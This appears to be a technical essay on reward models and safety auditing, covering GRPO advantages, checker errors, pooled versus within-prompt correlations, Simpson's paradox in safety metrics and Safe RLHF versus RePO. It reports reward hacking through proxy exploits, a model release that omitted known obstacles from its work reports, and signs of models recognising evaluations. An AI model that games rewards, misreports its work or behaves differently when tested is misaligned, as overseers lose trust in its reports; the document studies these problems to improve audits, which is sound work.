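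A correlation between two traits within prompts can mislead a reward model too. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied how strongly the difference in truthfulness between two responses correlated with the difference in instruction-following. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.9 in the training data, the model's accuracy on similar data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

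### Checker errors that a whole group shares

Mathematics checkers also make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer because of its format. Each response's error is the group's average error plus the response's deviation from that average. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the average error, so the deviation is the only part of the error that affects the advantages.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a checker can make the same error on all eight responses in a group only if they are all right or all wrong. If it rejects eight correct answers because they all contain a fraction, the group gives no signal, but it would have given none with a perfect checker either.

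Errors that affect only some responses do more damage. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects the only one written as a fraction, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The group's whole signal comes from this error and trains the model to avoid fractions. If three of eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one of them, that answer's advantage goes from +1.29 to −0.58. If it rejects all three, the group provides no signal.

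Xin (2026) measured this clustering of errors in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* Xin used 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems, generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored by four rule-based checkers. Errors in the same group had a correlation of 0.53, which implies that about 53% of the variance in errors lies between groups, where centring removes it, and 47% lies within them.

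Xin expresses the same result as an effective sample size of 1.70, meaning that eight responses carry about as much information about checker errors as 1.7 independent ones. This is less harmful to training than it sounds, because eight identical errors would cancel exactly, even though their effective sample size would be 1.

The correlation varied widely with the kind of answer. It was 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for answers with square roots, but essentially zero for answers with units or percent signs. Errors over units are therefore more likely to affect only some of the responses in a group. They are also common with a strict checker. In a sample that human reviewers labelled, a checker that required an exact text match was right on only 60% of answers with units, while one that compared numerical values was right on all of them.

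Xin also recalculated the advantages with each checker. For any two checkers, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response that one encouraged and the other discouraged. This is reassuring about the choice among these four checkers, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that all four share. With each checker, about two-thirds of groups had no signal.

The correlation of 0.53 calls for caution because Xin calculated it from the checkers' verdicts, without using the human labels, and pooled problems of different difficulty. If a checker errs often on some problems and rarely on others, errors will cluster by group even when they are independent among responses to the same problem. As Xin acknowledges, the study doesn't separate this effect from that of a shared answer format. It also didn't train models to convergence, so it is still unknown how much the remaining errors change behaviour.

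### Reward hacking and the pooled correlation

The distinction between the two correlations also matters for a formal definition of reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted to distinguish a reasonable reward that fails when optimised from one that was bad from the start. For example, training a model to minimise the true reward would produce bad results, but nobody would call that reward hacking.

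Their definition has two conditions. First, the proxy (the reward used in training) must correlate positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a *base policy*, usually the model before this training. Second, the policy that maximises the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy. The correlation covers all state-action pairs. For a model that gives a single response, these are prompt-response pairs, so the correlation is pooled across prompts.

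A proxy can meet the first condition and still rank the responses to every prompt in the wrong order. Here is an invented case with two equally common prompts, on each of which the base policy gives responses A and B half the time:

| | True reward of A | True reward of B | Proxy for A | Proxy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Hard prompt | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

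The covariance between proxy and true reward is +0.16 between prompts and −0.01 within them. Each reward has a variance of 0.17, so the pooled correlation is 0.15/0.17, or about 0.88. On each prompt, though, the correlation is −1. A policy that maximises the proxy always gives response B, and its average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The proxy counts as hacked under this definition, but it never "broke down" under optimisation, because it pushed the policy in the wrong direction from the first update. Within each prompt, it is the kind of reward that the first condition was meant to exclude. Under a definition based on the within-prompt correlation, it would count as a bad proxy instead.

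Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the proxy can still guide improvement if the trainer penalises departures from the base policy strongly enough. For single responses, a bound of this kind follows from the definition of correlation:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta P$ are the changes in average true reward and average proxy, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and $r$ is their correlation. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the variance of the probability ratio $\omega$ and measures how far the policy has moved.

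The invented case is consistent with the bound. If the probability of B rises from 0.5 to $0.5+\delta$ on both prompts, the first term in brackets is about $0.49\delta$ and the second is about $0.94\delta$. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement, and a trainer who maximised it would leave the policy unchanged.

The pooled correlation is still an awkward choice for single responses. With a fixed prompt mix, $\Delta R$ and $\Delta P$ depend only on differences within prompts, because $\omega$ averages 1 on each prompt. If the within-prompt correlation is positive, the same bound holds after we subtract each prompt's average from both rewards and recalculate $r$ and the standard deviations. In the invented case the within-prompt correlation is −1, so every gain in the proxy is a loss in true reward.

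The gap between the two correlations depends on the reward. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both for a GPT-5 judge that scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that about 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about prompts and only 0.06 from agreement about responses to the same prompt.

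Because the within-prompt signal was weak, choosing the response with the judge's highest score gained only 21% of what perfect choices would have gained over random ones. The gain was low partly because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, which left two-thirds of pairs tied. When the judge compared two responses directly instead, the gain on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. Landesberg didn't measure the effect on training, but tied responses would also receive equal advantages in GRPO.

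The pooled correlation makes more sense in long tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues also study traffic control, where the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. The policy's actions affect which traffic conditions it faces later, so a proxy that ranks those conditions correctly is useful even if it ranks the actions within each condition poorly. The pooled correlation loses this advantage for single responses because the mix of prompts is fixed.

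A positive within-prompt correlation doesn't rule out hacking either. Suppose the base policy gives a good response 49.5% of the time, a bad one 49.5% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −5, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The correlation on this prompt is about +0.43, so a small idealised update would raise the true reward. But the policy that maximises the proxy always gives the exploit, and its true reward is −5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by relying on the second condition. It proves that the policy maximising its corrected proxy gets at least as much true reward as the base policy, which no correlation measured before training can guarantee.

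## Auditing aggregate safety metrics

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model and records how often each gives an unsafe response:

| | Share of test before | Share of test after | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Agent tasks | 50% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Whole test | | | 5.5% | 3.0% |

The new version is less safe in both settings, but the headline rate falls because chat now makes up 90% of the test instead of half. At the old mix, the change in behaviour raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points. The composition effect lowers it by 4.0, for a net fall of 2.5. Someone who saw only the headline rate would conclude that unsafe responses had almost halved.

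### Which figure to trust

Judea Pearl argues that when pooled and separate figures disagree, as in Simpson's paradox, the causal question determines which to use. Suppose a drug trial splits its results by sex. The drug can't change a patient's sex, so comparing treated and untreated patients of the same sex removes a possible distortion. If the trial instead splits its results by blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with similar blood pressure hides part of the benefit. The pooled figures are then more reliable, as long as the trial assigned the drug at random.

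To compare the two versions of the model, we need to know why the prompt mix changed. If it changed only because the developer added thousands of chat prompts to the test set, the model didn't cause the change, and both versions should be evaluated on the same mix. The unsafe rate then rises from 5.5% to 7.0% on the old mix, or from 1.9% to 3.0% on the new one.

If the test follows real traffic, users may have moved to chat because the new version is better at it. In that case, the release caused the shift, and the fall from 5.5% to 3.0% correctly measures how the release changed the rate users encounter, provided they wouldn't have moved anyway.

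Harm can increase even when the rate of unsafe responses falls. For example, if traffic grew from 500 chats and 500 agent tasks to 4,500 chats and 500 agent tasks while the unsafe rate fell from 5.5% to 3%, the number of unsafe responses rose from 55 to 150.

Neither the pooled rate nor the rate at a fixed mix shows how bad the worst contexts are. The 12% rate for agent tasks could mean that every task has a 12% chance of going wrong, or that one task in eight goes wrong 96% of the time and the others never do. The developer could fix or block a small set of dangerous tasks, but would need a different remedy for a risk spread evenly across all tasks. An audit therefore has to keep results for individual prompts.

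### An audit step by step

An audit that keeps changes in behaviour apart from changes in the mix could go as follows:

1. Choose the prompts and their weights before seeing any results, and use the same ones for every version of the model. If usage shifts later, apply the new weights to the stored rates for each prompt, for the old version as well as the new one. This needs no new responses unless people have started asking for things that the set doesn't cover.
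2. Sample several responses to each prompt at every checkpoint, with the same sampling settings and the same grader. If the grader changes, regrade the old responses too. Otherwise a stricter grader will look like a less safe model.
3. On each prompt, subtract the old unsafe rate from the new one. Average these changes, and also list the rates by category and the prompts with the highest rates.
4. When the headline figure uses a changing mix, publish the within-prompt change and the composition effect next to it.
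5. During training, log each response's prompt, reward, final advantage and trait level. For each trait of concern, calculate its covariance with the advantage and its pooled covariance with the reward.
6. Check the trait rate on the fixed prompts as training proceeds, since spillover can move a trait against its covariance with the advantage.

For the sixteen responses in the praise example, step 5 gives a pooled covariance with reward of +0.0625 and a covariance with the GRPO advantage of about −0.094. When the two have opposite signs, the covariance with the advantage better indicates what the update reinforces. It also includes any division by the group's standard deviation, which the covariance with raw reward leaves out.

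GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group, so multiplying each advantage by the response's trait level and averaging gives the within-prompt figure. With a constant baseline, the advantages don't sum to zero, so the same average also includes the between-prompt part. Subtracting each prompt's average trait level from its responses' trait levels before multiplying removes that part with any baseline.

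Soubki and colleagues argue that, throughout training, developers should monitor traits the reward doesn't target. The fixed test questions in their hint experiment are a good model for step 1. The researchers measured hint-following directly every five updates, using different responses from those used for their Price-equation estimates, so an unlucky sample couldn't distort both in the same way.

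The covariance in step 5 has to come from the training batches, because copying a hint could earn a reward in training but never on those test questions.

### Standard errors when responses share a prompt

Eight responses to one prompt carry less information about the model's overall unsafe rate than single responses to eight prompts. If a prompt tends to provoke unsafe behaviour, several of its responses will probably be unsafe. With $m$ responses per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor of

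$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. The same formula gives Xin's effective sample size of 1.70 for checker errors in a group of eight.

If an audit samples eight responses to each of 500 prompts, with an unsafe rate of 5.5% and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is 4.5 times what it would be for independent responses. The 4,000 responses are therefore worth about 889 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.76 percentage points instead of 0.36. A *clustered standard error* makes this correction by treating the prompt as the unit of sampling. An auditor can get much the same result by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, and recalculating the rate each time.

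Comparing two versions on the same prompts has the opposite effect, because most of the variation between prompts cancels. Suppose the rate rises from 5.5% to 7.0%, half the variance is again between prompts, and the true change has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across prompts.

| How the auditor compares the versions | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| A different random set of 500 prompts for each version, clustered | 1.15 points |
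| Either design, treating all responses as independent | 0.54 points |
| The same 500 prompts, using the change on each prompt | 0.44 points |

A rise of 1.5 points is only 1.3 standard errors if the two measurements use different prompts, and could easily be chance. If they use the same prompts, it is 3.4 standard errors. Treating the responses as independent makes the standard error too small when the prompts are different and too large when they are the same.

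The error of 0.44 includes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, since another 500 might have changed by different amounts. If the auditor only wants to know what happened on these 500, the error drops to 0.38, because the only remaining uncertainty comes from sampling responses.

The covariances in step 5 need the same treatment. Each group supplies one estimate of the covariance between trait and advantage, and the standard error comes from the spread of those estimates, so a batch of 256 prompts with 16 responses each provides 256 estimates, not 4,096.

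### Automated searches for reversals

An auditor who has only a table of results, with columns such as language, topic and tool use, can use a program to search it for reversals. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines such a search. The program picks two sets of records that differ in one attribute, such as English and French prompts, and compares how often a yes-or-no outcome occurs in each. It then splits both sets by another attribute and checks whether the difference reverses or disappears.

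The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with three values each define about a million possible sets of records, because each attribute can be fixed at one of its three values or left open.

Many of the reversals such a search finds are duplicates. In a safety log, "agent task" and "has browser access" might pick out exactly the same prompts, and two graders might flag the same responses. Yang and colleagues construct a table of seven records in which one reversal appears in eight forms, because three pairs of columns carry the same information. On real datasets, 20.3% to 47.8% of the reversals were redundant. Their algorithms group the duplicates, handle millions of records and cut the running time by up to 60%.

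Removing duplicates shortens the list, but the remaining reversals may not matter. The definition applies to observed frequencies, so a handful of records can satisfy it by chance. The auditor also can't determine from a search alone which of the two comparisons answers their causal question.

An auditor who wants to know what training reinforces can group the responses in a GRPO log by prompt, without searching for a grouping, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. A search is more useful after the audit has found a change, to look for the kinds of prompt that account for it.

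### Noise, false alarms and endless subgroups

One objection to comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt is that the results for any one prompt are mostly noise. If a prompt's true unsafe rate is near 50%, the rate estimated from eight samples has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.25. Reducing the latter to 0.05 would take 200 responses to that prompt from each checkpoint.

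Rare behaviour is even harder to measure on a single prompt. If all eight sampled responses are safe, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The average over 500 prompts can still be precise, so step 3 is to average the changes before drawing conclusions about the model.

Testing many prompts also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 25 of 500 prompts even if nothing has changed. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which sets the threshold at 0.0001. But with eight samples per prompt, no change on a single prompt could meet that threshold. The largest possible change, from no unsafe responses to eight, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.00016 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

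*Partial pooling* is a better way to use small samples. It estimates each prompt's rate as a weighted average of the prompt's own result and its category's average, with more weight on the category when the prompt's result is noisier. Zeng and colleagues used the same idea to estimate baselines. Suppose agent tasks have an average unsafe rate of 12%, and the tasks' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With eight responses to a prompt, the prompt's own result gets a weight of about 0.46.

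| Unsafe responses out of 8 | Raw rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 29% |
| 8 | 100% | 52% |

These estimates are more accurate on average, but they are least accurate for the prompts that matter most to a safety audit. If a task goes wrong every time, partial pooling roughly halves its apparent rate. The method also assumes that nothing known in advance sets one task in the category apart from the rest. A sensible auditor uses the estimates to decide which prompts to sample another hundred times, rather than accepting 52% as the risk for the task with eight unsafe responses.

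Any set of prompts can be divided further, and in Dai and Wang's constructions, each new division can reverse the conclusion. A developer who wants a reassuring result, or a critic who wants an alarming one, could try different categories until one produces it.

Fixing the categories before testing prevents developers from choosing them after seeing the results. The categories should match decisions the developer could actually make, such as restricting access to a live server or turning off a tool. However, they can't include contexts nobody has thought of yet. When a new version can do something its predecessor couldn't, there may also be no earlier rate for comparison.

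Auditors can still explore other splits if they confirm their findings on data they didn't use in the search. They might search half of the prompts, pick the five most worrying categories, and test only those five on the other half. The corrected threshold is then 0.01 instead of 0.0001 or less. The estimates from the second half will usually be less extreme, because the chosen categories stood out in the first half partly by chance.

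Confirming that a category of prompts is a problem requires new prompts from that category, because new responses to the same prompts can only confirm a problem with those prompts. A held-out set also becomes a little more like training data each time a developer consults it and adjusts the model. Rare failures are easy to miss when the set is split in half, since a dangerous kind of prompt that appears only three times in the whole set may not appear in both halves.

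### GPT-6.2 Astra: level scores and a specific regression

In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the release. Both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

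A single average over all the tests could have hidden the omissions. Suppose 20 equally weighted tests each had a 5% failure rate, and the rate on two of them rose to 15%. The average would rise only to 6%, and a small improvement on the other tests would cancel even that. OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting the regression separately, on a page of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) titled "Blocker Deception".

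Each test score is an average over prompts, so an unchanged score can mean that behaviour stayed the same on every prompt, or that it improved on some and got worse on others. Readers would need the changes on individual prompts, or at least their spread, to tell which happened.

The published regression doesn't establish what caused the omissions. A grader used in training may have given higher scores to reports that sounded complete than to reports on the same task that admitted a problem. OpenAI could test this by labelling omissions in the training batches and calculating their covariance with the advantage. If the covariance were near zero or negative, spillover from other prompts or a different training stage would be a more likely cause.

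Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that "we are losing ground", because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. There is some support in the card for his worry about evaluations, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently on requests it takes to be real, an audit with fixed prompts may measure only its behavior on requests it takes to be tests. Repeating those prompts would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves in actual use. Adding prompts drawn from actual use would help, as long as the rest of the setup doesn't reveal that it is a test.

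### Limits on average harm

Averages also cause trouble when developers use them as safety targets in training. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. A response counts as safe if its cost $C$ is zero or less. The trainer then maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le 0$$

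Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones under a limit on average cost, an effect they call *safety compensation*. For example, if a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes.

The scale used for cost makes it easier for safe responses to offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng and colleagues describe a cost model trained partly on labels of whether each response is safe, which makes $C$ the log-odds that a response is unsafe. A cost of +5 then means a 99.3% chance of being unsafe. Lowering another response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its chance of being unsafe from 0.7% to 0.005%, which hardly matters, but it cancels the whole +5. Limiting the average *probability* of harm would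 remove most of this effect, but would still allow a high rate of harm on one prompt in exchange for a low rate on another.

Safe RLHF maximises reward minus $\lambda C$, where $C$ is the cost and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Even if a per-prompt baseline removes each prompt's average cost from the advantages, the average over all prompts still affects the update through $\lambda$. Once safe prompts bring that average below zero, $\lambda$ falls, which weakens the penalty on the remaining unsafe responses.

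Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a constraint on average cost did not make the model safer, but training with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), reduced the number of unsafe responses.

### Limits on every prompt

RePO replaces the cost with $\max(C,0)$, so a response gets no credit for being safer than the threshold. Training rewards helpfulness in every response and penalizes harm only in unsafe ones. The weight on the penalty can only rise during training, up to a cap.

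The method sorts responses by their raw cost because an advantage doesn't show whether a response is safe. If all eight responses to a prompt are unsafe, the least harmful still has a below-average cost, and a purely relative score would treat it as a success. Peng and colleagues likewise note that a favourable cost advantage in their PPO-style training doesn't imply a safe response.

Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B were trained, and the results were compared with those of Safe RLHF. The responses reported as safe in the table are those the learned cost model classified as safe.

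| | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation, where low-cost responses offset unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost is well below the limit, but 23% of its responses are unsafe.

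The reason RePO did better is less clear from this comparison. RePO also reached a lower average cost, so part of its advantage may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general, which a stricter limit on average cost might also have provided. The cost model that scored these results also guided the training. GPT-4, judging a largely different set of prompts, rated 72.0% of responses from the RePO version of Alpaca and 68.6% from the Llama version as safe, against 51.2% and 45.9% for Safe RLHF. These ratings support the ranking, though many of RePO's responses were still unsafe. Because the evaluation used one response per prompt, it can't show whether the failures were spread out or concentrated on a few prompts.

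Per-prompt limits are also hard to optimise. Peng and colleagues call finding a policy that is safe on every prompt-response pair "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". The usual theory behind multipliers such as $\lambda$ requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and there may be none if the constraints are strict. A model that samples its tokens will also usually give every possible response a nonzero probability, so it can't rule out unsafe ones completely without a filter.

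In practice, RePO minimises the average of $\max(C,0)$. This stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but a reduction in the penalty on one prompt can still offset an increase on another. For example, the average penalty falls if one prompt's cost $C$ drops from 5 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 4.

The later *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the constraint on average cost, on the grounds that enforcing it for every sample leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". Like RePO, it uses a penalty that is zero below the threshold, but it averages the costs before applying the cut-off. With a threshold of zero, the costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, so there is no penalty. RePO applies the cut-off to each response first, which gives costs of 0 and 5 and an average penalty of 2.5.

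Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its harm limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. But the limit is still on expected harm, so low harm on some prompts can still offset high harm on others.

A separate limit for each category is a workable compromise. In the opening example, the new version's overall unsafe rate of 3.0% would pass a 5% limit, but its 12% rate on agent tasks would fail the same limit. Each category needs enough prompts to estimate its rate, and low unsafe rates on some prompts can still offset high rates on others in the same category.

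Stricter limits also take more responses to check. To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate on a single prompt is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 responses with no failures. Doing this for 500 prompts takes 149,500 responses at every checkpoint. Checking a 1% limit on a whole category takes only 299 responses in total, again with no failures, if each comes from a different, randomly chosen prompt in the category.
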